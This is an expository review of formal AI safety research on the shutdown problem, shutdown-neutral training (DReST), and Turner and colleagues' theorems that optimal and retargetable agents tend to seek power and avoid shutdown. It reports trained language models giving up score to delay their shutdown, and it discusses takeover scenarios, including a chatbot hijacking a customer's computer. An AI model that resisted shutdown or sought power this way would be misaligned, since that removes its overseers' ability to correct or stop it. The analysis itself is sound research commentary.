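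In one of the theorems, an agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. Whichever it chooses, what it expects to happen after a press stays the same, and so does what it expects without one. Its choice changes only the chance of each, so it tries to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects without one, and tries to cause a press if it has the opposite preference.

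The proof assumes that the agent has transitive preferences that don't depend on which other options are available, prefers a higher chance of a better result, and plans by working backwards from its later choices. It also assumes that the agent doesn't care whether it tampered with the button, as long as the results are the same.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that a human's request to shut down changes the situation. An agent that cares about human wishes may prefer obeying the request to defying it, even if the results are otherwise the same. It may also take the request as evidence that continuing would be harmful, as the robot does in the off-switch game. Thorstad argues that to show shutdown would be difficult in a potential catastrophe, one has to assume that the agent cares little about human preferences or is badly mistaken about them. The theorem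 doesn't establish either assumption. Carey's sign error shows one way an agent could be badly mistaken.

### Training agents to be neutral about shutdown

The theorems also require complete preferences, meaning that for any two outcomes the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) proposes replacing this requirement with POST, short for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". An agent that satisfies POST cares how well it does before a given shutdown time, but has no preference between being shut down earlier and later. Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, implies neutrality, which roughly means that the agent never gives up anything it values to change when shutdown is likely to happen. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* objects that incomplete preferences tend to become complete,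 which would bring back the incentive to interfere with the button.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, designed a reward scheme called DReST to train such agents. The agent repeats the same task many times and can choose how long each attempt lasts. On attempt $i$, its reward is

$$\lambda^{\,n - (i-1)/k}\;\frac{c}{m}.$$

Here $c$ is the agent's score, $m$ is the best possible score for the length it chose, $k$ is the number of available lengths, and $n$ is how often it has already chosen this length. The constant $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and two lengths, choosing the same length twice multiplies the second reward by about 0.95, while switching multiplies it by about 1.05. The agent can't tell which attempt it is on, so it does best by choosing a length at random and then scoring as high as it can in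 that time. According to the journal version of the paper (2025), agents with the optimal policy for this reward satisfy POST.

The first experiments used simple agents in small gridworlds. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks for 100 million steps to collect coins in gridworlds with a button that delays shutdown. They measured neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of how long to run before shutdown, which is 0 for a fixed choice and 1 for an even split between two lengths. In new gridworlds, agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0, while DReST agents scored 0.75 with PPO and 0.77 with A2C. The DReST agents also collected a larger share of the coins available in the time they had chosen, 74% compared with 67% and 64% for the ordinary agents.

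Thorstad points out that this share doesn't count the coins an agent misses by not pressing the delay button. An ordinary agent presses it whenever more time would bring more coins, but a neutral agent presses it only about half the time, however many coins it would gain. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness. Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful in the everyday sense, and the team plans to test this.

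Cullen and colleagues also trained language models to choose between shutdown times described in text. They reran the experiments after finding that the order of the options had affected some results. *Towards shutdownable agents*, updated in October 2026, reports that the neutrality of four models with 8 to 20 billion parameters rose from at most 0.06 with an ordinary reward to between 0.65 and 0.88.

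A further test offered the models a kind of choice they had not seen in training. In one example, a model has a 65% chance of early shutdown, when its work would score 3, and a 35% chance of late shutdown, when it would score 9. It can reduce the chance of early shutdown to 25%, but this costs 2 points at either time. The average score rises from 5.1 to 5.5, so a model that maximizes its expected score would take the offer. A neutral model would always refuse. The table gives the share of answers that accepted, including in a follow-up test where the average gain was at most 0.6 points:

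| Model | Ordinary reward | DReST | Small gain, ordinary reward | Small gain, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

Added randomness alone doesn't explain the reductions. Random answers would push the rates towards 50%, but Qwen's rate in the small-gain test fell below 50%. And the models still accepted at least 95% of offers that improved the score for one or both shutdown times without lowering it for either.

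Training moved all four models towards neutrality, but in the main test each still gave something up to delay shutdown about two thirds of the time or more. According to the theorem, an agent that satisfies POST and the other conditions would never do this. Learning to choose at random between shutdown times in one kind of question was not enough to give the models the preferences the theorem assumes.

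## Turner and colleagues' theorem that optimal policies tend to seek power

Thornley's theorems start from an agent's preferences, but Turner and colleagues assumed nothing about them. They considered every possible reward function on an environment's states and worked out which actions are optimal for most of those functions.

Turner and colleagues wanted to make an older argument precise. Omohundro and Bostrom had argued informally that highly intelligent agents will tend to pursue survival and resources because these help with nearly any goal. Other researchers replied that people who worry about this are projecting human drives onto machines. The theorems show that the structure of the environment alone can produce the tendency, without any such drives.

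The paper changed a lot between its first version in 2019 and its publication at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, a post from that period, describes the early results as covering only infinitely farsighted optimal policies in deterministic environments, with each state's reward drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. The 2021 version also covers environments with randomness, and it applies to individual reward functions as well as to distributions over them.

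### Eight states and their visit distributions

The paper's running example is an environment with eight states. With simpler names than the original arrows, these are the possible moves:

| State | Where the agent can go next |
|---|---|
| Start | L0, R0 or shutdown |
| L0 | L1 or L2 |
| L1 | L1 or L2 |
| L2 | L1 |
| R0 | R1 or R2 |
| R1 | R1 or R2 |
| R2 | R1 or R2 |
| Shutdown | Shutdown |

The only difference between the left and right sides is that the agent can stay at R2 indefinitely but has to leave L2 after one step.

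Turner and colleagues attach rewards to states and describe each policy by its *visit distribution*, which is the discounted number of visits it makes to each state. Suppose the agent goes right, moves on to R2 and stays there. It visits the start once, R0 one step later and R2 at every step after that, so the visit distribution gives the start a weight of 1, R0 a weight of $\gamma$ and R2 a weight of $\gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \cdots = \gamma^2/(1-\gamma)$. At a discount rate of 0.9 these weights are 1, 0.9 and 8.1. The return is the sum of the weights multiplied by the rewards:

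$$V_R^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{s'} f^{\pi,s}(s')\,R(s').$$

The environment determines a fixed list of visit distributions, and the reward function determines only which of them scores highest. From the start state, one distribution begins with shutdown, four begin with going left and six begin with going right.

Some entries don't matter, because no reward function makes them uniquely optimal. For example, alternating between R1 and R2 is never better than staying at whichever state has the higher reward. Alternating between L1 and L2 can be best, however, because the agent can't return to L2 any other way.

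### POWER

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by averaging the best achievable return over a distribution $D$ of reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}_D(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\bigl[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\bigr].$$

The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in state $s$ and has no control over that reward. The remaining rewards have weights that add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so the factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

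Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent in the shutdown state can only stay there, so its POWER is the average of one draw, 1/2. From R1 the agent can settle at R1 or R2, whichever pays more. The larger of two such draws averages 2/3, and that is the POWER of R1. L1 comes out in between. When L2 pays more than L1, the agent can collect the better reward only at every second step, which gives

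$$\text{POWER}(\text{L1}) = \frac{1}{1+\gamma}\left(\frac{2}{3} + \frac{\gamma}{2}\right),$$

or about 0.59 at a discount rate of 0.9.

One action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with higher POWER. L0 has the same POWER as L1, and R0 the same as R1, so going right from the start seeks the most POWER and shutdown the least. If two states can each reach the other in one step and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$. So for a patient agent, whose $\gamma$ is close to 1, only steps that are hard to undo make much difference to POWER.

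POWER depends on the distribution over reward functions. If the only reward function is one that gives 1 for being shut down and 0 for everything else, shutdown has a POWER of 1 and R1 has a POWER of 0. So the claim that R1 gives the agent more power than shutdown also needs the qualifier "for most distributions".

POWER also counts options that a real learner would never find. An appendix describes an environment with $10^{10^{10}}$ actions. Half of them lead to a state from which two final states are easy to reach. The other half lead to a state from which the agent can reach three final states, but two of these each require one specific action. With rewards drawn uniformly, the second state has the higher POWER, 3/4 against 2/3. But a learner that tries actions at random will almost certainly miss both hidden actions, so for this learner the second state is worth only 1/2. Turner and colleagues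 therefore also defined a version of POWER that uses the policies an agent knows instead of the optimal ones. By that measure, the learner gains power by going to the first state. Their theorems about power-seeking use the optimal version.

### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most" needs a definition. Turner and colleagues group reward functions into *orbits*. A reward function's orbit is the set of every reward function made by rearranging its rewards among the states. If the eight states have eight different rewards, the orbit has $8! = 40{,}320$ members. A reward function that assigns 1 to one state and 0 to the others has an orbit of only eight.

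Something holds for most reward functions if it wins or draws a vote in every orbit. For two quantities $f_1$ and $f_2$, such as whether going right and going left are optimal, the definition requires that

$$\bigl|\{R' \in \text{orbit}(R) : f_1(R') > f_2(R')\}\bigr| \;\ge\; \bigl|\{R' \in \text{orbit}(R) : f_1(R') < f_2(R')\}\bigr|$$

for every $R$. The same definition works for distributions over reward functions, whose orbits come from permuting the states in the same way.

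This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most", because ties don't count and an even split is enough. In the orbit of eight, at a discount rate of 0.9, going right is best for three members (those that reward R0, R1 or R2), going left is best for three, shutdown is best for one, and the choice makes no difference for one. The statement "Right is optimal for most reward functions" is consistent with this three-to-three split.

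Pairwise comparisons also don't combine into an overall ranking. Most distributions in an orbit may give R1 at least as much POWER as L1, and most may give L1 at least as much as shutdown, but these can be different majorities. The paper notes that its results don't show that most distributions rank all three in that order.

### The matching argument

Proposition 6.9 compares two actions in the same state. Suppose the options after action $a$ contain a copy of the options after action $a'$, meaning that relabeling some states turns every visit distribution available after $a'$ into one available after $a$. Under some further conditions about which states the agent can reach by other means, $a$ is optimal at least as often as $a'$ in every orbit, and it tends to seek at least as much POWER. Both results hold at every discount rate.

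In the eight-state environment, the relabeling swaps L0 with R0, L1 with R1 and L2 with R2. Call it $\phi$, and write $\phi R$ for the reward function with the rewards swapped in this way. Anything the agent could do on the left under $R$, it can do on the right under $\phi R$ for exactly the same return. Anything it can do on the left under $\phi R$ earns what some behavior on the right earned under $R$. So if going left is strictly better than going right under $R$, the best returns line up as follows:

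$$V_{\text{left}}(\phi R) \;\le\; V_{\text{right}}(R) \;<\; V_{\text{left}}(R) \;\le\; V_{\text{right}}(\phi R).$$

Going right is therefore strictly better than going left under $\phi R$. The swap doesn't change the value of shutdown, so if left beat shutdown before the swap, right beats it afterwards. Swapping twice restores the original reward function, so two different reward functions never have the same partner. Each reward function that favors left thus has its own right-favoring partner in the same orbit, and no orbit contains more reward functions that favor left than favor right.

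The matching fails in the other direction because the right side has an extra option. Suppose the reward is 1 at R2, 0.7 at shutdown and 0 everywhere else. At a discount rate of 0.9, going right to R2 returns 8.1 and shutdown returns 6.3, so going right is optimal. After the swap, the reward of 1 is at L2, but the agent can be there only every second step. Going left then returns about 4.3, so shutdown is optimal, not left. The proposition also includes the result that the reverse statement, "left is optimal for most reward functions", is false when there is a useful extra option of this kind. Proving this requires only one orbit in which right is optimal for more reward functions than left.

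Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room with a vase in it. Breaking the vase strictly reduces what the robot can bring about later, so by the same reasoning, under most reward functions the robot has no reason to break it immediately.

### Average reward and shutdown

Proposition 6.9 does not apply directly to shutdown in this environment, because no relabeling of states turns the path to shutdown into a path through either side. An agent that shuts down reaches its final state in one step, while an agent that goes left or right must first pass through L0 or R0.

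Turner and colleagues avoided this problem by considering agents that maximize average reward over an unlimited future. This average depends only on the agent's *recurrent state distribution*, the share of time it spends in each state in the long run, and not on the states it passes through on the way. From the start state, the agent can end up spending all its time at L1, R1, R2 or shutdown, or dividing its time equally between L1 and L2 or between R1 and R2.

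Theorem 6.13 applies the matching argument to these long-run patterns. If one set of them contains a relabeled copy of another, and neither set shares states with the remaining patterns that could be strictly best, then average-optimal policies tend to end up in the larger set. The right side contains two copies of shutdown, at R1 and R2, and the left side contains one, at L1. So under most reward functions, ending up on either side is at least as good as shutdown.

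Corollary 6.14 is the result people usually mean when they cite the paper. If an environment has at least two states in which the agent can stay forever, average-optimal policies tend not to end up in any particular one of them. This implies little about whether a robot avoids the center of a room, because the robot may still pass through the center on its way somewhere else. But an agent can't leave a terminal state, so an agent that will end up elsewhere has to avoid it completely. Environments often represent shutdown as a terminal state.

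With independent uniform rewards it is possible to calculate how strong the tendency is. Let the reward for shutdown be $x$. Shutdown is best if R1 and R2 both pay less than $x$, which has a probability of $x^2$, and if L1 and the average of L1 and L2 are also below $x$. The probability of that last condition is

$$G(x) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{3}{2}x^2 & \text{if } x \le \tfrac12, \\[2pt] -\tfrac12 x^2 + 2x - \tfrac12 & \text{if } x > \tfrac12. \end{cases}$$

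The probability that shutdown is best is therefore

$$\int_0^1 x^2\,G(x)\,dx = \frac{113}{480} \approx 23.5\%.$$

Going left is best in 29.4% of draws and going right in 47.1%. Without L2, each of the four states in which the agent can stay would be best in a quarter of draws. L2 adds another way for going left to be best, which slightly lowers the percentages for the other states.

For nearly one in four random reward functions, an optimal agent shuts itself down immediately. The share is this high because the agent has so few alternatives in this environment.

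Using average reward changes the comparison with shutdown. A reward function that gives 0 in one state and 1 everywhere else has eight permutations. At any discount rate between 0 and 1, the two with the 0 at L0 or L1 make shutdown optimal but not going left. Only the one with the 0 at shutdown makes going left optimal but not shutdown. Shutdown is therefore optimal more often than going left in this orbit. With average reward, a single step at L0 does not lower the average, so the two are optimal equally often. Turner and colleagues proved that POWER changes continuously with the discount rate, so an action that strictly seeks POWER at a rate of 1 also does so at rates close enough to 1. They left the corresponding question about which actions are *optimal* to future work.

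### Three quarters of every orbit, and Pac-Man

The 2021 paper shows that, in every orbit, shutdown is average-optimal for no more reward functions than avoiding shutdown is, but it doesn't show how large the difference is. It left open whether having a million relabelings instead of one would guarantee a stronger tendency. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that it would. That paper mainly extends the theory to agents that are not optimal, but an appendix also strengthens the original results. In the eight-state environment, avoiding shutdown is average-optimal for at least three quarters of every orbit.

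The reason is that shutdown can trade rewards with three other states. Take a reward function that makes shutdown strictly best and exchange shutdown's reward with that of L1, R1 or R2. In this example L2 pays 0.2 throughout:

| | Shutdown | L1 | R1 | R2 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | **0.8** | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Shutdown |
| Exchange with L1 | 0.1 | **0.8** | 0.3 | 0.5 | Left |
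| Exchange with R1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | **0.8** | 0.5 | Right |
| Exchange with R2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | **0.8** | Right |

Each reward function that favors shutdown yields three that favor avoiding it. None of these is counted twice, because the state with the highest reward among the four identifies which exchange produced the reward function, and undoing that exchange recovers the original. Shutdown can therefore be strictly best for at most one member in four, or 10,080 in an orbit of 40,320. The 23.5% for uniform rewards is slightly below this limit. It can't exceed the limit because drawing every state's reward from the same distribution makes all members of an orbit equally likely.

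In general, if the agent can end up in $n$ other states for each shutdown state, at most one in every $n+1$ members strictly favors shutdown, so the bound tightens quickly in larger environments.

Turner and colleagues' larger example is the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. They kept the game's rules but replaced its usual score with reward functions that could assign any value to any state. In their example, a ghost is just to the left of Pac-Man, so going left leads straight to a "game over" state that he can't leave, while thousands of other long-run patterns are available in other directions. Corollary 6.14 implies that going left tends not to be average-optimal, even though almost none of the reward functions resemble the real score.

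Turner and Tadepalli give a simplified version with three final outcomes: the ghost, a cherry and an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. The ghost has the highest utility in two of them, and in the other four Pac-Man does best by staying alive. They suggest that in the full game, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make dying immediately optimal.

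### Limits stated in the paper

The theorems cover finite MDPs in which the agent sees the full state, which excludes many real tasks. They also require one set of options to contain an exact relabeled copy of another. Turner and colleagues expect this to be common in environments with a regular layout, such as a building with several similar rooms, but irregular randomness can break the match. They wanted future work to cover sets that are only "almost similar".

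The proofs cover only optimal policies. They are hard to extend to trained ones because the matching argument assumes that, after the rewards are swapped, the agent will find and choose the option that is now best. An optimal agent does so by definition, but a trained agent might not, for example because it never reached R2 during training.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their voting analogy gives every permutation the same weight, although designers may be much more likely to specify some than others. A designer who wants a robot to switch itself off when finished will choose one of the permutations that reward shutdown, even if there are few of them. Philosophers and others have since stressed the difference between counting reward functions and predicting what a real system will do.

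An action can also seek more POWER than another and yet be less likely to be optimal. In one of the paper's examples, going north leads to a state from which the agent can settle in any of three places, while going northeast leads to a state that offers only two of those three. With uniform rewards the POWER values are 3/4 and 2/3, so going north seeks more POWER. But north is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, against 2/3 for northeast, because going north is a detour unless the extra place is the best of the three. Theorem 6.13 correctly implies that the agent will usually end up in one of the two shared places, but it doesn't determine which way the agent will go. Ranking actions by POWER and by probability of being optimal gives the same order at a fork in the road, where each action leads to its own separate set of long-run patterns and one set contains a copy of the other. Turner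 and colleagues think such forks are common wherever actions are irreversible.

Turner and colleagues' most alarming claim is a conjecture that, at discount rates near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". The eight-state environment contains no resources and no other agents, and the agent avoids shutdown by going to a different state. To show that it would resist a person with an off button, one would have to include the person and the button in the transition probabilities and check that the required symmetry holds. Turner and colleagues wrote that they did not yet understand formally when POWER-seeking policies tend to disempower others. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that they move from avoiding shutdown to gathering resources "without extended argument".

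In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral dissertation that includes the theorems, Turner (2022) went beyond them and predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. A year later, Turner described *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a popular account of the same results, as "practically irrelevant to alignment".

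### Does the result depend on how the states are drawn?

An early objection, from a commenter called ofer among others, was that the theorems rely on counting states, and whoever draws the diagram chooses how many states there are. For example, the shutdown state could be split into ten final states, each with its own reward, and the agent could choose among them. With uniform rewards and everything else unchanged, shutdown would then be best for 76% of sampled reward functions instead of 24%.

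Turner once accepted this objection but later rejected it. *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics* argues that an analyst can't draw the diagram at will. A trained policy takes in observations and outputs actions in particular formats, such as game screens and numbered moves. Once engineers have fixed those formats, the rules of the task determine which states exist and how they connect. The claim that Pac-Man's "game over" screen stands for "5 googolplex" different states is a claim about the format, so anyone can check it, and it is false. If it were true, optimal policies would tend to choose death, because dying would lead to so many different states.

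Another commenter replied that this only moves the choice to an earlier stage. An engineer could describe Pac-Man with three states, namely the start, death and indefinite survival, and most reward functions in that model would not favor survival. Turner agreed that no single format is correct. To make a prediction, Turner suggested considering the formats engineers might actually use, deciding which goals they are likely to assign in each, and then applying the theorems. Turner thought it plausible that the choice of format would make little difference in practice, but did not claim to have shown it.

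The theorems' results are not arbitrary, because what counts as a state is a fact about the given system. But a description of the physical situation is not enough to determine the results. The theorems can give different results for two robots in the same room, with the same off switch, because the robots' software records different things.

### Rewards for states and rewards for histories

In Ofer's own example, a student writes about everything they do in a blog that nobody reads, and the modeler includes the blog in the state. Every sequence of actions then leads to a different state, and the diagram becomes a tree with the same number of branches at every point. So all states have equal POWER, and the tendency to keep options open disappears. A reward function on such states is in effect a reward function on whole histories of actions.

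Suppose the agent in the eight-state environment always has three buttons to press, some of which may do the same thing, and the state includes a log of its first ten presses. After the tenth press, the state no longer changes. If the log keeps recording after shutdown, each of the three opening moves, including shutdown, leads to $3^9 = 19{,}683$ possible final logs. With independent uniform rewards, each log is equally likely to be the best, so shutdown is best exactly a third of the time. If the only change is that the log stops at shutdown, shutdown leads to just one final state, while the other two moves together lead to 39,366. Shutdown is then best in about one draw in 39,000.

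Ofer accepted that the usual tendency should appear when the agent can lose its influence over the environment, as it does when the log stops, so the disagreement was about cases in which it can't. Ofer described a sales chatbot whose reward is the money a customer pays. Its state is all the text so far, including messages it sends after the customer has closed the window. The diagram is a regular tree, so POWER is the same everywhere. Yet if some message would let the chatbot take over the customer's computer, and then many others, sending that message might bring in the most money.

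Turner replied that this shows what is optimal for one reward function, while instrumental convergence is a claim about most of them. If nothing in the world can limit which text the chatbot sends next, most reward functions on transcripts give it no incentive to pursue a takeover rather than send any other string of words. More generally, Turner thought the theory should depend on the states, because they determine which goals a reward function can express.

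Ofer thought "most" was the wrong standard, because nobody draws reward functions uniformly from all possible ones, and those with a short description, like "the money the customer pays", deserve more credence than those that assign an unrelated number to every transcript. Turner answered that one can build this preference for simplicity into the distribution and calculate POWER from that. The orbit theorems would still hold, but they give a simple reward function no more weight than any of its scrambled permutations. Whether simple reward functions tend to favor power-seeking in such an environment is a separate question, and Turner said anyone who thinks they do would have to show it.

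## Turner and Tadepalli's extension to agents that are not optimal

The matching argument behind the 2021 theorem assumes that an agent always takes the best option. Turner and Tadepalli showed that a much weaker assumption is enough, namely that the agent's choice changes accordingly when the rewards of two outcomes are swapped. An agent can meet this condition even if it chooses poorly or deliberately picks the worst option. They called this property *retargetability* and argued that some reinforcement learning algorithms have it.

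### The definition and the simplest proof

Turner and Tadepalli describe a decision procedure by a function $p(X \mid \theta)$, the probability that the agent brings about an outcome in the set $X$ when the procedure's parameter is $\theta$. The parameter is usually a utility function or a reward function. The procedure may be an agent that compares plans, or a whole training run that turns a reward function into a policy, which then acts in the environment. For a training run, $p$ includes the effects of random starting weights and of chance in exploration.

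Take two sets of outcomes, A and B. A procedure is *simply retargetable* from A to B if there is one permutation $\phi$ such that, for every $\theta$,

$$p(A \mid \theta) > p(B \mid \theta) \;\Longrightarrow\; p(A \mid \phi\theta) < p(B \mid \phi\theta).$$

Whenever the agent is more likely to end up in A, applying $\phi$ to the parameter makes it more likely to end up in B. If this holds, then in every orbit at least as many parameters favor B as favor A. The proof again uses the matching argument, since $\phi$ gives each parameter that favors A its own partner in the same orbit, and the partner favors B.

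A stronger version uses $n$ permutations. Suppose the permutations turn each parameter that favors A into $n$ variants that favor B, and no two of the original parameters share a variant. Suppose also that the variants all belong to $\Theta$, the set of parameters under consideration. Then in every orbit, at least $n$ times as many parameters favor B as favor A, and B is at least as likely as A for at least $n/(n+1)$ of the parameters.

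### One item in box A and two in box B

Suppose box A holds a pen, and box B holds a cup and a book. The utilities 2, 1 and 0 can go to the three items in six ways. Consider five ways of choosing an item:

- A maximizer takes the item with the highest utility.
- A softmax chooser, also called a Boltzmann-rational agent, picks each item with a probability proportional to $e^{u/T}$, where $u$ is the item's utility and the temperature $T$ is 1 here.
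- A "best of two" chooser draws two items at random, possibly the same one twice, and keeps the better.
- A satisficer picks at random among the items whose utility reaches a threshold, here 1.
- A random chooser ignores the utilities.

The table gives the probability that each of them takes the pen. Each row covers two of the six assignments because this probability doesn't depend on which of the other two items is worth more.

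| Pen's utility | Maximizer | Softmax | Best of two | Satisficer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 67% | 56% | 50% | 33% |
| 1 | 0% | 24% | 33% | 50% | 33% |
| 0 | 0% | 9% | 11% | 0% | 33% |

The first three choosers favor box A only when the pen has the highest utility. In those cases, swapping the pen's utility with the cup's or the book's makes them favor box B, so these choosers are retargetable with $n = 2$. They favor B in four assignments and A in two.

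The satisficer and the random chooser meet the definition trivially because they never favor A. A program that always took the pen would not meet it, but one that always took the cup would, even though changing the utilities has no effect on what that program does. Retargetability from A to B therefore rules out a preference for A that the permutations can't overcome, which is a weaker condition than the everyday idea that someone can steer the agent wherever they like.

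Turner and Tadepalli wrote that two thirds of the assignments strictly favor B for the satisficer. But in their own numbers, as in those above, only a third favor B and the rest are ties. The discrepancy doesn't affect the theorem, which requires only that A not be ahead too often.

Each column of the table averages one third. If the agent's choice depends on the items' utilities but not on their labels, then shuffling the utilities at random gives every item the same chance of being chosen, however well or badly the agent chooses. Two of the three items are in box B, so on average the agent picks from B two thirds of the time.

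### Which procedures the theorem covers

Turner and Tadepalli proved the result for any procedure whose probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the available options. The proof uses two facts about such a procedure. Exchanging the utilities of the pen and the cup exchanges their probabilities, and the agent is at least as likely to pick something from box B as to pick the cup. If the agent favors the pen under utility function $u$, and $\phi$ exchanges the pen's utility with the cup's, then

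$$p(\text{pen} \mid \phi u) = p(\text{cup} \mid u) \le p(B \mid u) < p(\text{pen} \mid u) = p(\text{cup} \mid \phi u) \le p(B \mid \phi u).$$

So the agent favors B after the exchange.

Besides the five choosers above, the theorem covers agents that draw any fixed number of plans at random and keep the best. It also covers agents that minimize expected utility, since minimizing $u$ is the same as maximizing $-u$.

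Turner and Tadepalli's result is proved only for some quantilizers. A quantilizer ranks its options by utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of a base distribution, which gives each option a starting probability. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers as a safer alternative to maximizers. Turner and Tadepalli's proof requires a uniform base distribution, and they conjecture that the result also holds if no option in A has a higher starting probability than any option in B. Without some such condition, the result can fail. Suppose the base distribution gives the pen 90% and the other two items 5% each, and $q$ is one half. The quantilizer then takes the pen with probability 100%, 90% or 80%, depending on whether the pen's utility is 2, 1 or 0, so no permutation of the utilities makes box B more likely than box A. A base distribution that strongly favors ordinary, harmless actions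 could exempt a quantilizer from the result in the same way.

If the parameter is a utility function, the theorem also doesn't apply to a program that only imitates recorded human behavior, because such a program doesn't have one. If the people it imitates stay in A, it will probably stay there too.

As in the 2021 paper, B must also contain relabeled copies of A, not just more options. Suppose box B holds two lottery tickets instead of the cup and the book. One ticket wins the cup with 70% probability and the book otherwise, and the other has the odds reversed. If two of the three prizes are worth 1 and the third is worth 0, a maximizer takes the pen whenever it is worth 1, because neither ticket is then worth more than 0.7. That happens in two of the three possible assignments, so most of this orbit favors box A, although B contains more options.

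### Montezuma's Revenge

To apply the theory to learning algorithms, Turner and Tadepalli considered the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The player starts in a room with a key and has to get past deadly traps to collect treasure elsewhere. Rewards are rare, so the game is hard for reinforcement learning. Turner and Tadepalli asked which algorithms would tend to produce agents that leave the first room.

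Turner and Tadepalli first considered only the first move, which has five options, including climbing down a ladder. Each option has a fixed reward. A learner tries moves 100 times and afterwards always makes the move with the highest estimated reward. If it explores with probability $\varepsilon$ on each trial, the chance that it never tries the best move is at most $(1-\varepsilon/4)^{100}$. When this chance is small, exchanging the ladder's reward with that of another move redirects the learner, so it is retargetable away from the ladder with $n = 4$. They treated the chance as close to zero without giving a value for $\varepsilon$. The bound is about 8% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ but 78% at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, which would be too high to support the proof.

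We can infer little about where an agent ends up from a tendency in its first moves. Suppose the agent will die unless it climbs down the ladder. If rewards are assigned to first moves, most permutations of those rewards favor some other move, and the agent dies. If they are assigned to later outcomes, most permutations favor an outcome the agent can reach only by surviving, so it climbs down. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less concerning than over final outcomes, but also less useful in practice.

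They therefore considered the screen that the player sees after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible if the agent has left the first room, because they can show other rooms, scores and inventories. If the reward function can give any value to any screen, an agent that maximizes the reward of the final screen tends to leave. Here $n$ is the number of screens that require leaving divided by the number that don't, rounded down. An agent that picks a final screen at random and then reaches it also tends to leave. This is very different from pressing buttons at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare picking a random screen to driving to a random destination, and pressing random buttons to turning the steering wheel at random.

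Most of those reward functions would look like noise to a person. A more realistic one gives a fixed reward for each key, sword, torch or amulet the player holds at the end, so it has only four weights. The player can get only a key in the first room, but elsewhere can end up with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. The key's weight can therefore be swapped with any of the other three, so for at least three quarters of every orbit, a perfect planner is at least as likely to leave the first room as to stay.

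All this still assumes an agent that knows how to reach every item. A learning algorithm has to discover the items first, and for this step the argument becomes less formal:

1. The original deep Q-network (DQN) scored zero on the game in published tests, so it never picked up the first key. Changing the value of the items could not have affected its training, because it never received a reward for one. Turner and Tadepalli infer that it would stay in the first room whatever the four weights were, so it is not retargetable.
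2. Now suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms and learns to fetch a sword. Turner and Tadepalli assume that all four weights are positive and different. If the trained agent stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword, because otherwise the agent would have gone to get the sword. Exchanging the two weights then makes the agent leave.
3. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that solved the game, explores much more and remembers how to return to places it has found. They expect it to be more retargetable still.

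The second step is less informative than it looks. In the same example, the agent can also finish with both the sword and the key, which is worth more than the key alone for any positive weights. An algorithm that had learned to get both would therefore always leave, even if the weights were exchanged. The exchange matters only for an algorithm that has learned to get the sword but not both items.

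The assumption about the weights also excludes the case where every reward is zero. Permuting zeros has no effect, and an agent trained without any reward tends to stay in the first room.

Turner and Tadepalli did not test this argument experimentally. They took the DQN result from earlier work by other researchers and did not train Go-Explore with different item weights. There are only 24 ways to assign four different weights to the items, so one could test the argument directly by training the same algorithm on each assignment and counting how many of the agents leave.

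### How much of the gap this closes

The theorem improves on the 2021 result because it can apply to a trained policy that is far from optimal. Its proof doesn't depend on the architecture or the learning algorithm. But applying it requires showing that the training process is retargetable, which is a claim about what training would have produced with other reward functions. Inspecting one finished model can't establish this, and for a large model, each direct check would require another training run.

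A learner trained for a finite time can easily fail the condition. In the earlier two-action example, the learner that rarely tries action B chooses A about 90% of the time, even though B gives more reward. If A gave more reward, the learner would choose A almost always. It is more likely to choose A in both cases, so it is not retargetable from A to B.

Turner and Tadepalli expect that if a procedure becomes retargetable in the limit of unlimited training, the resulting tendency will usually appear after some finite time. They conjecture that this holds under "rather mild conditions", one of which must deal with ties. For example, the satisficer above favors box B in two assignments and is indifferent in four. A learner that approached this behavior but always slightly preferred the pen would favor A in those four assignments at every finite time, so the tendency would never appear. Even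 without ties, different reward functions may need very different amounts of training.

The theorem also still counts every permutation equally. An analyst can partly correct for this by restricting $\Theta$ to parameters that a designer might plausibly choose, but the permuted parameters then have to be plausible too. If a designer always gives the pen the highest utility, every exchange that would redirect the maximizer lies outside $\Theta$. The theorem then gives no reason to expect box B, and the maximizer takes the pen every time. The theorem fits the item weights in Montezuma's Revenge better than it fits arbitrary rewards for screens, because a designer might well assign the weights in any order.

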